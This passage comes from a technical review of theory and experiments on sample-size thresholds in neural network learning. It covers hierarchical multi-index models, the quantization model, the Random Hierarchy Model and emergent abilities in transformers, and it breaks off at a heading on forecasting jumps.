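If the lowest piece has degree 3 or more, its contribution near q = 0 is much smaller than q²/2, however large λ is. Zero therefore remains a peak, and the best value of q can change only when a distant peak becomes higher. This is why Nguyen and Barbier's features jump once the learner has subtracted their linear pieces. For He₃ scaled to variance 1, the squared overlap q jumps from 0 to about 0.645 at λ = 1.46. The prediction error falls in proportion to q³, so the jump removes only 27% of the error that the feature contributes.

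The permanent peak at zero is also an obstacle for fast algorithms, because AMP stops at the first peak it reaches. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam's thresholds are only a constant factor higher than the ideal ones, which would leave the exponents unchanged. The i^(4γ) thresholds for even links without a degree-2 piece give reason to doubt this conjecture, and experiments at a single dimension, d = 200, cannot settle the question.

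### Features in sequence during one-pass training

Two papers from 2025 prove that features also appear one after another in one-pass training. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study even links with an information exponent above 2, such as He₄, and train both layers of the network together. Once a neuron has matched a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, so the remaining neurons move towards other features. The order depends on the neurons' random starting positions as well as the features' strengths, because a neuron that starts closer to a feature matches it sooner.

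With a fixed learning rate η, feature i appears after a number of steps proportional to 1/(η·aᵢ), apart from differences in the starting overlap. For γ = 1, the first four features therefore appear at times in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, and the error falls as 1/n during the run. But η must be small enough that random errors in the gradient don't hide the weakest feature to be learned, which makes η proportional to that feature's strength. With the best η for each sample size, the features appear at sample sizes in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9 : 16, and the final errors of these separately tuned runs fall as n^(−1/2). The error curve from one long run can therefore be steeper than a curve made from many tuned runs, even though the features are the same.

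*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for He₂. If γ is above 1/2, one-pass training needs about d samples times a power of log d. The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of length 1, which ordinary training does not enforce. In a simulation without this restriction, with d = 3200, 2400 features and γ = 1, the error still followed a power law.

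In the limit of infinite d, the squared overlap with each feature is a step function of training time, but at realistic sizes the rise is gradual. When the features don't interfere with each other, each squared overlap follows a logistic curve that starts near 1/d. At d = 1000, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between 68% and 132% of the time at which it reaches one half. With γ = 1, the third feature therefore begins to rise before the second has finished. Even at d = 1,000,000, the range is 84% to 116%, and the fourth feature begins to rise before the third has finished.

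### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that smooth power laws are sums of sudden gains. The model assumes that a network learns discrete units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that the frequency with which predictions use each quantum falls as a power law.

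Suppose the i-th quantum is relevant to a fraction of examples proportional to i^(−2γ), and a network needs some fixed number τ of relevant examples to learn it. The number of quanta learned from n examples then grows as (n/τ)^(1/(2γ)), and the excess error falls as (n/τ)^(1/(2γ) − 1). The error has the same exponent in the hierarchical multi-index model, but later features are hard to learn there because they affect every label only weakly, whereas in the quantization model they are hard to learn because they are rare.

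The multi-index theories derive the threshold that the quantization model assumes. They also derive the order of learning from the feature strengths. However, they assume that these strengths follow a power law, so they don't explain why natural data should produce one.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, in which the i-th most common subtask appears with frequency proportional to i^(−1.4). Each subtask asks for the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and extra input bits identify the subtask. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the error on each subtask stayed high and then dropped suddenly at its own sample size, while the average error followed a power law. This shows that sudden drops on separate subtasks can combine into a power law in neural networks, but the researchers designed the task to have separate subtasks.

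The model is less accurate for training time. It predicts the same exponent for training steps as for data, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this usually underestimates how fast the error falls during training. The error may fall faster because a fixed learning rate doubles the exponent within a single run, as Ren and colleagues found. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a different explanation, the Domino model, in which learning one skill sets off the next.

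### Telling hidden jumps from gradual improvement

A power law in the average error is not evidence of hidden jumps. Ren and colleagues point out that their exponent for sample size is the same as in linear models, where learning is gradual. The following table compares three ways of learning features with strengths 1/i. In the first, each feature jumps to perfect recovery when n/d reaches i². In the second, each feature's squared overlap is zero up to that point and 1 − i²d/n afterwards. In the third, every feature has a linear signal, and its recovery improves gradually from the first sample, according to the averaging formula from the first section.

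| n/d | Jump to perfect recovery | Continuous transition | Gradual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| 400 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| 1600 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.039 |

In all three columns, the error roughly halves each time the data quadruples. The columns differ by a constant factor, which an experimenter could not interpret without knowing the exact strengths and noise level.

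The difference is much clearer in the overlap with a single feature, measured below that feature's expected threshold. At a quarter of the threshold sample size, gradual improvement gives a squared overlap of 0.2, while a feature with a true threshold stays at the level of a random guess, which is about 0.001 at d = 1000 and less as d grows. The runs should also be examined individually, because averages can hide jumps, as they did in Bocchi and colleagues' simulations.

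This test requires knowing the features or estimating them reliably from a much larger data set. Errors on individual examples are easier to measure but harder to interpret, because one prediction may depend on many features. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia language models' error on most individual word predictions fell at several model sizes, and fell in a single drop on only some. A single drop is evidence of a sudden gain, but a gradual curve could reflect many small jumps or gradual learning. Those curves also compare models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text, so they can't be used to locate a threshold in the number of samples.

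## Layered targets, where one learned representation reveals the next

In the previous section, every feature was a direct function of the input, and learning one made the others only slightly easier to find. A layered target builds features out of other features, so a learner may be unable to detect the later ones until it has recovered the earlier ones. The staircase targets described earlier work this way with single directions, while each step in the models below reveals a set of nonlinear features.

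Depth can reduce the number of samples needed because a target's degree depends on the coordinates used to express it. If the label is a quadratic function of some quadratic functions of the input, it has degree 4 in the input but only degree 2 in the intermediate features. Depth helps when the target has what Dandi and colleagues call low-degree compositionality, which means that at every layer, the next set of features has a detectable low-degree correlation with the label, given the features already learned. This is a stronger requirement than being easy to represent. Deep networks can represent many layered functions with far fewer neurons than shallow ones, but some of those functions give a learner no initial signal.

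### Two quadratic steps instead of one quartic step

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the reduction in sample size can be calculated. The input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The first hidden layer has d^ε features, each a random quadratic function of the input. A random quadratic function of those features gives a single number, and a readout function turns that number into the label. With d = 100 and ε = 1/2, there are 10 hidden features, and each has its own coefficients for the 5050 squares and pairwise products of the inputs.

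Suppose the readout leaves the number unchanged, so the label has degree 4 in the input. Kernel regression with fixed features needs about d⁴ samples to learn it, as for any other degree-4 polynomial, which is 100 million at d = 100. In the high-dimensional limit, it does no better than guessing with fewer samples. At d = 100 it could do slightly better, because about 4% of the label's variance comes from its degree-2 component, which takes only about d² samples to learn.

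A layerwise learner starts by treating the 5050 products as new coordinates. In these coordinates, the hidden features are 10 directions and the label is a quadratic function of the projections onto them, much as in phase retrieval. The learner can therefore average the label-weighted covariance matrix of the products and take its top eigenvectors. The label spreads its dependence over d^ε features, so the largest signal eigenvalues are only of order d^(−ε/2). The noise eigenvalues are of order √(d²/n), because there are about d² coordinates. The signal exceeds the noise once n is above the order of

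d^(2+ε)

At d = 100, learning the first layer takes 100,000 samples, which is almost all of the total. The learner then has to find a quadratic function of 10 known features, which takes about d^(2ε) = 100 samples, and fit the readout as a function of one variable.

The thousandfold saving leaves out constant factors. A general degree-4 polynomial in 100 variables has 4.4 million degree-4 coefficients, while the first hidden layer has 50,500. By this count the saving is about 90-fold at d = 100, although it still grows as d^(2−ε).

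Recovering the second layer matters more when the readout is complicated. If the label is the cube of the final number, it has degree 12 in the input and degree 6 in the hidden features. A learner that recovered the 10 features and fitted the rest with a kernel would need about 10⁶ samples. The layerwise learner finds the final number first, so it only has to fit a cubic in one variable, and its total stays near 10⁵ samples.

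These sample sizes are only partly proved. For ε below 1/3, Tabanelli and colleagues prove that the matrix has the predicted signal along the true feature directions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that its top eigenvectors point in those directions. Dandi and colleagues describe the recovery as proven, but their theorem has the same limitation.

### What the experiment can distinguish

Dandi and colleagues tested the model with Neural LoFi, their layerwise filtering algorithm, which replaces the explicit products with 20,000 to 50,000 random neurons. They used ε = 1/2, a tanh readout and four input dimensions between 80 and 140, and averaged over 10 runs. With few samples, the test error stayed near its starting value and the overlap with the hidden features was close to zero. Near n = d^2.5, the error fell and the overlap rose. For d = 100 and a million samples, ten eigenvalues were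 separated from the bulk, one for each hidden feature. Tabanelli and colleagues found a change near the same scale using the explicit products.

The simultaneous changes are good evidence that the error falls because the learner has found the hidden features, but weaker evidence that the exponent is 2.5. A threshold of 10·d² samples would equal d^2.53 at d = 80 and d^2.47 at d = 140, which would be very hard to distinguish from d^2.5 on these plots. The experiment also barely tests how the threshold depends on the number of hidden features, which varied only from 8 to 11. It does show that the learner succeeds with far fewer than d⁴ samples.

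The true intermediate features of photographs are unknown, so the evidence for them is qualitative. In a convolutional version of Neural LoFi trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer produced colour and edge detectors. Dandi and colleagues show one feature that responded to edges and contrast in general at the first layer, but only to more structured patterns after further layers.

### Depth with hidden linear directions

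*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) shows that depth also helps when the first hidden layer is linear. In one example, the input has √d hidden directions. The target applies He₂ + He₃ to each projection, adds the results with random weights and passes the sum through tanh. At d = 100 there are 10 directions, and a three-layer network can recover them from about d^1.5 = 1000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once these are known, the weighted sum is a cubic function of 10 known projections, and estimating it also takes about 10³ = 1000 samples. A fixed kernel needs about 10,000 samples for the quadratic part of the target and a million for the cubic part.

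The proof assumes the layers are trained one after another. In simulations, the same reduction in dimension seemed to occur when ordinary backpropagation trained all three layers together. Earlier proofs for three-layer networks covered a single hidden quadratic feature, first with d⁴ samples and later with d².

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Images and text are not Gaussian, and their parts often have interchangeable versions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model to study this structure. The model generates an input from its label in L steps. The label is one of n_c classes, and the first step replaces it with one of that class's m different strings of s symbols. Each later step replaces every symbol with one of that symbol's m different strings of s symbols, so the final input is s^L symbols long.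 The rules are random, but no string can come from two different symbols.

Strings that come from the same symbol are synonyms, because swapping them never changes the label. A learner that identifies the synonyms at the lowest level can replace each string with a single symbol, which shortens the input by a factor of s. Doing this at each of the L levels gives the label.

The learner can find synonyms by counting how often each string appears with each class, because synonyms have the same class frequencies and other strings usually have different ones. For example, with 8 classes, 8 symbols at every level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the input is 8 symbols long and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

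Within one class, there are 8³ = 512 ways to choose one rule at each of the three levels above the first two input symbols. These choices lead to 64 possible pairs of symbols, so each pair can be produced in 8 ways on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, and this variation is the signal for learning.

With n training examples, each pair appears together with each class about n/512 times, so chance changes the count by a fraction of about 1/√(n/512). This noise equals the signal when n/512 = 8, which gives n = 4096. The general formula is

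n ≈ n_c·m^L

The number of symbols in the vocabulary cancels out. Each extra level multiplies the threshold by m and the input length by s, so the threshold grows as a power of the input length, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and recorded the training-set size at which the test error fell below a tenth of its chance level. The formula matched these sizes across different numbers of synonyms, levels and symbols. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. So did deep networks whose features stayed almost fixed during training, which shows that depth without feature learning isn't enough.

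Another experiment checked the mechanism by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. The activations became insensitive to swaps at all levels at a single sample size, the same one at which the error fell. A likely reason is that the lowest level has the weakest correlation with the label. Once the learner can replace the lowest strings with single symbols, the remaining problem has only L − 1 levels. In the example, the threshold for that problem is 512, far fewer samples than the learner already has.

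Some learners can succeed with fewer examples than the formula gives. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that comparing each string's frequencies across all the classes, and grouping similar strings, reduces the number needed by a factor of √n_c. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 4096 to about 1450. It is not known whether ordinary training can achieve this.

They also apply the formula to CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels (L) and 5 to 15 synonyms (m), it predicts 1250 to 34,000 images, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. But the values of m and L are guesses, and the range is so wide that the actual number would probably fall within it even if the formula were wrong.

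### A proof for deep convolutional networks

Most proofs about feature learning cover at most three layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can train an L-layer convolutional network on the Random Hierarchy Model with close to m^L samples.

The procedure trains one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from only the first string at its level. This prediction is poor, but it is good enough because the layer's output approximates the probability of each class given the string, so synonyms produce nearly the same output and other strings produce different ones. The next layer receives these outputs in place of the hidden symbols, which the learner never observes. A layer of random nonlinear features then pushes different strings further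 apart, which keeps small errors from growing as they pass through the network.

The network's design includes the string length s, so the learner doesn't have to discover where one string ends and the next begins. The proof also requires that no possible string is too rare and that strings with different meanings have different enough class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that random rules satisfy these conditions with high probability in one range of sizes, where s, m and the vocabulary grow like the logarithm of the input length.

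The bound on the sample size also includes polynomial factors in m, s, L and the vocabulary size. These factors become negligible relative to m^L for long inputs in that range, but they could be much larger than the 4096 samples in the small example. The theorem supports the m^L scaling but doesn't determine the exact threshold. It also doesn't prove that shallow networks fail, and that claim still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

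### Two hidden layers that appear together

The layerwise methods above recover the lowest layer first. Nguyen and Barbier calculated what an ideal Bayesian learner could learn about a two-hidden-layer network, and found that neither layer can be learned before the other. The network has k₁ neurons in its first hidden layer and k₂ in its second, with both widths proportional to d, and the labels are its outputs plus noise. As in their one-layer model, the learner knows everything except the input weights. The activation function has no Hermite pieces below degree 3.

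Below a sample size of order k₁·d, the learner finds nothing in either layer. At that scale, its overlaps with the first layer and with the strongest features of the second layer jump to positive values together. With d = k₁ = 100 and all constants set to one, this happens at 10,000 samples. If the strengths of the second-layer features fall as 1/i, about 10 of them are learned in this jump. In the corresponding network with one hidden layer, the first feature is learned at only about 100 samples.

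The learner needs the first layer to get useful inputs for the second, but it cannot tell how the first layer affects the label until it knows the second. Suppose the learner knows the second layer perfectly and has an overlap q with the first. Each activation function cubes a small correlation, so the network's output and the label have a correlation of only about q⁹. For small q, this is far too small to outweigh the q²/2 penalty in the Bayesian score, so the overlap has to jump, as it does for single features of degree 3 or more.

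After the jump, the error is of order k₁·d/n, whatever the strengths of the second-layer features. This is because the first layer has k₁·d weights to estimate, and estimating them contributes at least as much error as the second layer does. Further second-layer features still appear at their own sharp thresholds, but each removes only about 1/d of the remaining error, or 1% at d = 100, so the error curve would look like a smooth 1/n decline.

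This calculation is also heuristic. Nguyen and Barbier's predicted errors agreed well with simulations, but the simulations again started with the learnable features already correct, so they don't test where the jump occurs. The claim that nothing is learned below the jump also depends on the activation function. If the activation had a linear component, the label would contain a linear signal, and the error would start to fall at n of order d.

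A fast algorithm may need much more data than the ideal learner because the label's lowest-degree term in the input has degree 9. Neural LoFi detects only signals of degree 1 and 2, so it would find nothing at the first layer.

### Hierarchies without a low-degree signal

Cagnetta and colleagues tested a hierarchy with no such signal. They chose the rules of the Random Hierarchy Model so that every string was equally common in every class, at every level. The data still had layers and synonyms, and the networks had the right architecture, but their test error stayed close to chance even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with larger vocabularies.

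With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this task is the parity of all the input bits. Parity without noise is easy to learn by solving linear equations modulo 2. The failure therefore comes from the training method, which relies on partial correlations, not from a lack of information in the data.

A weak signal can also raise the threshold without removing it. In the two-level polynomial model, the main signal is proportional to the linear Hermite coefficient of the readout, so it vanishes if the readout is even. For a squared readout, the remaining signal eigenvalues are of order d^(−ε) instead of d^(−ε/2). Comparing them with the noise as before gives an estimated sample size of d^(2+2ε) instead of d^(2+ε), which is a million samples when d = 100 and ε = 1/2.

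Dandi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter recovers nothing from a Gaussian multi-index target with an information exponent of 3 or more, unless a transformation of the label restores a signal of degree 1 or 2. Searching for degree-3 signals directly would require tensors instead of matrices, and finding a hidden direction in a noisy tensor can be much harder.

### Training all the layers at once

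Practitioners usually train all the layers together, but most of the proofs are for training them one at a time. A layer trained alone may fit part of the target that belongs to a higher layer, and once its weights are fixed, nothing can correct the mistake. Joint training may avoid this problem. Ren and colleagues rule it out for layerwise training by requiring the signal that reaches each layer to be "clean", and cite earlier work on a target where layerwise training fails because the lower layers need later correction. The sample size that layerwise training needs is therefore not a lower limit for joint training.

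In Dandi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary backpropagation needed fewer images and training steps than layerwise gradient descent to overtake Neural LoFi, which is consistent with an advantage for joint training.

Joint training also removed the clean layer-by-layer sequence described earlier, but a sample-size threshold can exist without it. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained all the layers of their networks together, the formula n_c·m^L still predicted when the networks succeeded. Every level became learnable at the same sample size, so the error curve had a single drop even for a target with three levels. The number of drops in such a curve is therefore not a reliable count of the layers of features the network has learned.

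## Sudden capability gains reported in transformers and language models

Language models train all their layers together, on text whose hidden features nobody has listed. Researchers therefore tend to notice a new ability when a benchmark score rises, and a steep rise can have many causes. Four tests help to decide whether a reported jump resembles the sample-size thresholds in the earlier sections:

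1. The jump appears as the training data grow, with model size and training time held fixed.
2. It gets sharper as the system gets larger.
3. An internal representation changes at the same point.
4. A theory predicted where the jump would occur, or how its location would move.

Montanari and Wang's phase-retrieval experiment does well on these tests because the neuron's overlap with the hidden direction rose near the α they had predicted. Small transformers are harder to analyse, but researchers can still control the training data and examine the models' internal workings.

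### Attention that switches from position to meaning

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention layers replace each list with a weighted average of the lists for all the tokens. The weights can depend on the tokens' meanings or on their positions, as when each token attends to the one before it. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated how much data a single attention layer needs before it uses meaning.

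Each sentence contains two tokens, each a Gaussian vector with d coordinates. In the main example, the correct output mixes the two tokens using weights that are 30% positional and 70% semantic. The positional part is fixed: each token keeps 60% of itself and takes 40% from the other. The semantic part depends on the tokens' projections onto a hidden direction. The learner has one trainable vector, and it marks position by adding a fixed vector to one token and subtracting it from the other. Attention depends on position if the trainable vector lines up with this fixed vector, and on meaning if it lines up with the hidden direction.

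The training loss has a positional minimum and a semantic minimum. In the high-dimensional limit, the positional minimum is lower when α is small, and the semantic minimum is lower above a critical α. At this critical α, the lowest minimum's overlap with the hidden direction jumps from zero to a positive value. The critical α rises with the positional share of the target, because the semantic part becomes harder to detect. Simulations at d = 1000 agreed well with the theory. In further runs at α = 1.5, with d between 10 and 500, the overlaps for the two minima clustered more tightly around separate values as d grew.

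This is a threshold in the amount of data, with a measured internal change and a predicted location, but it only concerns which minimum is lowest. In the main simulations, gradient descent started from the position marker or from the hidden direction itself, which a real learner doesn't know. From a random start, it could reach either minimum or get stuck in a different one, so the result is closer to the thresholds for ideal learners than to those for ordinary training. The derivation also assumes, without proof, that a version of approximate message passing converges.

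Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a simpler layer whose weights depend only on position. The attention layer made worse predictions below the critical α and overtook the simpler layer at or above it, depending on the target. Someone who watched only for this improvement could overestimate the α at which the internal change occurs.

### A minimum variety of training tasks

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts that each contained up to 16 examples of one linear regression task. Each example consists of an input x with eight coordinates and a label equal to w·x plus noise, where the vector w defines the task. They drew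 a fixed set of training tasks, reused them in many prompts, and then tested the transformers on new tasks.

They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. A memorizer assumes that every prompt uses one of the training tasks, and weights those tasks by how well they fit the examples. Ridge regression assumes that w could be any Gaussian vector, so it works equally well on new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizer. As the number of tasks grew further, it moved gradually towards ridge regression, and this gradual change by itself is only a crossover.

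The evidence for a transition comes from adding prompts without adding tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained the main network on 128 million prompts, and also on two and four times as many. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra prompts made the network less like ridge regression. Above about 33,000 tasks, they made it more like ridge regression, even though matching the memorizer would have given a lower training loss. If both trends continue beyond the fourfold range tested, the gradual change would become a step when the number of prompts is unlimited. A smaller network had a threshold between 2048 and 4096 tasks, and training it four times longer did not move the threshold.

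The threshold is a number of distinct tasks, so it measures the variety of the training data rather than the amount. The main network's layers have about eight times as many weights as the smaller network's, and its threshold is eight times as high, which is consistent with each network memorizing as many tasks as it could hold. But widening the main network further did not change its threshold, so limited memory can't be the whole explanation. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

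Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, later derived a transition of this kind in a simplified model. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which does not normalize the attention weights. For tasks of dimension d, it has about d² trainable weights, so it needs a number of training prompts proportional to d², each with a number of examples proportional to d.

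With k training tasks in d dimensions, no label noise, very long prompts and abundant training data, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by 1 − k/d of the label's variance until k reaches d. After that, the gap is zero. In 100 dimensions, 50 tasks leave a gap of 0.5 and 100 tasks close it. The quantity 1 − k/d is also the fraction of directions that k random tasks leave uncovered. The transition is continuous, with a corner at k = d. If the number of examples per dimension stays fixed, the corner becomes a smooth bend, however large d is.

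Parts of this calculation are not rigorous, but it matched simulations at around d = 100. Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. Their error peaked where the number of prompts matched the network's capacity to fit them, and the number of prompts at the peak grew in proportion to d², as predicted.

The task threshold grows in proportion to the dimension in both the theory and the 2023 experiments, but the experimental values are much larger. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2000 tasks per dimension, compared with one task per dimension in the linear-attention theory. A full transformer can memorize far more tasks than one linear layer, which may account for some of the difference.

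### Skills that depend on connected facts

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) built an artificial language to study skills that rely on many separate facts. The language has 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" or "walk". They divided both equally into ten classes and linked each entity to 15% of the properties in its class. A valid sentence must follow the grammar and pair entities only with permitted properties. A transformer learned to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words. Every training step used fresh sentences, and the results are averages over three runs.

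The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1000, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to almost always doing so, and the training loss dropped. Soon afterwards, its unscrambling and sentence building suddenly improved. After about 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities, including for pairs it had never seen. Accuracy on this check, which had levelled off, then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data and reached 30–35%. Memorizing the pairs in the training data would have given at most 20%.

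Lubana and colleagues explain this last change with percolation theory, which describes how isolated points join into large clusters. They treat an entity and a property as linked when the two appear together in a training sentence. With few links, the clusters are small. Once the number of links passes roughly the square root of (entities × properties), one cluster contains a substantial share of all the points. The network can then infer that an entity and a property belong together even if they never appeared in the same training sentence. For this language, the critical number is about 4000 links, out of 243,000 permitted pairs. The largest cluster grows continuously from zero, which is consistent with a curve that changes slope without jumping.

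This theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties should make the change come twice as late. The measured onset moved in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, as predicted. But the onset of unscrambling for sentences with descriptions moved in proportion to the 3/2 power of that number, so quadrupling it delayed the onset eightfold. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Lubana and colleagues also report that this exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for either exponent. The theory also doesn't give the training step at which the change occurs, because it doesn't specify how often a pair must appear in training before the network links it.

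The experiment increases data and training time together, so a slow escape from the starting point could cause some of the delay. Training to convergence on fixed sets of sentences of different sizes would separate the effects of data and training time. After rescaling, the curves for different numbers of properties had nearly the same shape, with no sign of the sharpening that percolation theory predicts for larger graphs.

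### Emergent abilities and the metric objection

The debate about large models first focused on model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that researchers could not predict by extrapolating from smaller models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size for families such as GPT-3 and PaLM. The curves for arithmetic, translation and several other tasks looked like steps. Because the horizontal axis was model size, these curves could not show a threshold in the number of samples.

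In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that the scoring method can create such steps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with the same probability, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are correct:

| Success per step | Average number of correct steps | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

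The average number of correct steps less than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the all-or-nothing score rises from near zero to 0.90. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored published results with continuous measures, most of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might remain.

The sharpening test can help identify this kind of artefact. To raise the all-or-nothing score from 0.1 to 0.9, the error per step must fall about 20-fold for a ten-step answer and 22-fold for a hundred-step answer. If the error per step falls as a power of n, longer answers move the rise to larger n but don't make it narrower on a logarithmic axis. A phase transition narrows on that axis as the system grows, so narrowing would be evidence against a pure scoring effect.

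Continuous measures can also mislead. Instead of exact scoring, arithmetic answers can be scored by the average distance between their digits and the correct digits. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is 21, this measure gives 22 and 11 the same score because each has one digit off by one, even though 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 by 10. A smooth average can also hide separate jumps, as in the sums of many features described earlier.

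Some jumps remain under continuous scoring. In the formal-language experiment, the loss itself dropped when the network learned to match subjects, verbs and objects. Lubana and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 in which continuous measures changed suddenly as a model gained a new ability. These results are evidence against the claim that scoring causes every jump, but they don't show that a sample-size threshold is the cause.

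Hong and Hong trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They report that statistics of the words it produced changed suddenly early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They tracked changes over training time in a model of a single size, so their evidence does not show whether the jump depends on the amount of data or whether it would sharpen in larger models.

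### Variation between training runs

Most published scaling curves use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and the order of its data. In one task, the transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

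As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the fraction of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs usually changed gradually. To check whether exact scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in each answer, and still found both groups.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead someone who trains only one network per size. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that successful runs score 90% while failed runs score zero. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a researcher with one run per size has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once from 0 to 90% and stay there, and the size at which it jumps will vary between researchers.

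Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the distribution of scores across runs. With eight attention heads per layer, successful runs first appeared at three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity the skill requires. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a single scaling curve can make the model size needed for the skill look larger than it is.

This randomness is compatible with a phase transition, because at any finite d the theory also predicts that some runs near a threshold will succeed and others will fail. A discontinuous transition should produce two separate groups of runs. If the range with mixed outcomes narrowed as the problem grew, that would be evidence of a phase transition. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the network for a fixed problem, so their results don't show whether the range narrows. Repeating the experiment with longer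 numbers or a growing amount of training data could test this.

They also ran an experiment that varied the data of a real language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

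| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. A score near zero means the model didn't produce valid answers. The jump therefore mainly reflects whether the model relearned the answer format. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

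This is closer to a sample-size experiment than most work on language models, because the model stayed the same while the task data increased. But a larger share of MMLU also meant a smaller share of news, and the original model had already learned the skill. A larger model (1.5 billion parameters) consistently reached about 25% or above with only 10% MMLU, but it trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

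### New attention patterns at the moment of a jump

A capability can also appear at a random point during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different training steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

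The probability of the correct answer stayed low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. At the same point in training, some attention heads, the separate units that compute attention weights within a layer, changed from nearly uniform attention to recognizable patterns. One head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

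To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues inserted them into the checkpoint just before the jump. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the new performance without changing the model's weights. This is much stronger evidence of causation than two curves that rise together. Some of the effect may come from selection, because they chose the heads that had most improved the answer to the same prompt.

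They then trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern. The input has 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three particular input bits. The loss fell in separate drops, each corresponding to learning the right inputs for one output bit. When they biased the attention weights towards the correct inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. The delay therefore came from finding the relevant inputs, as in the search for hidden directions, rather than from computing their parity.

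The difficulty also depended on how many input bits each output used. Very small and very large sets were always learnable, but by 32 input bits, sets of intermediate size were not. This fits the number of possible sets the learner has to distinguish, since there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32 but only one way to choose all 32. In a separate task, learning changed from smooth to abrupt as the inputs became longer. This suggests that the transition sharpens with input length, although the curves show progress over training time rather than sample size, and longer inputs also meant fewer examples per batch.

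### Forecasting a jump

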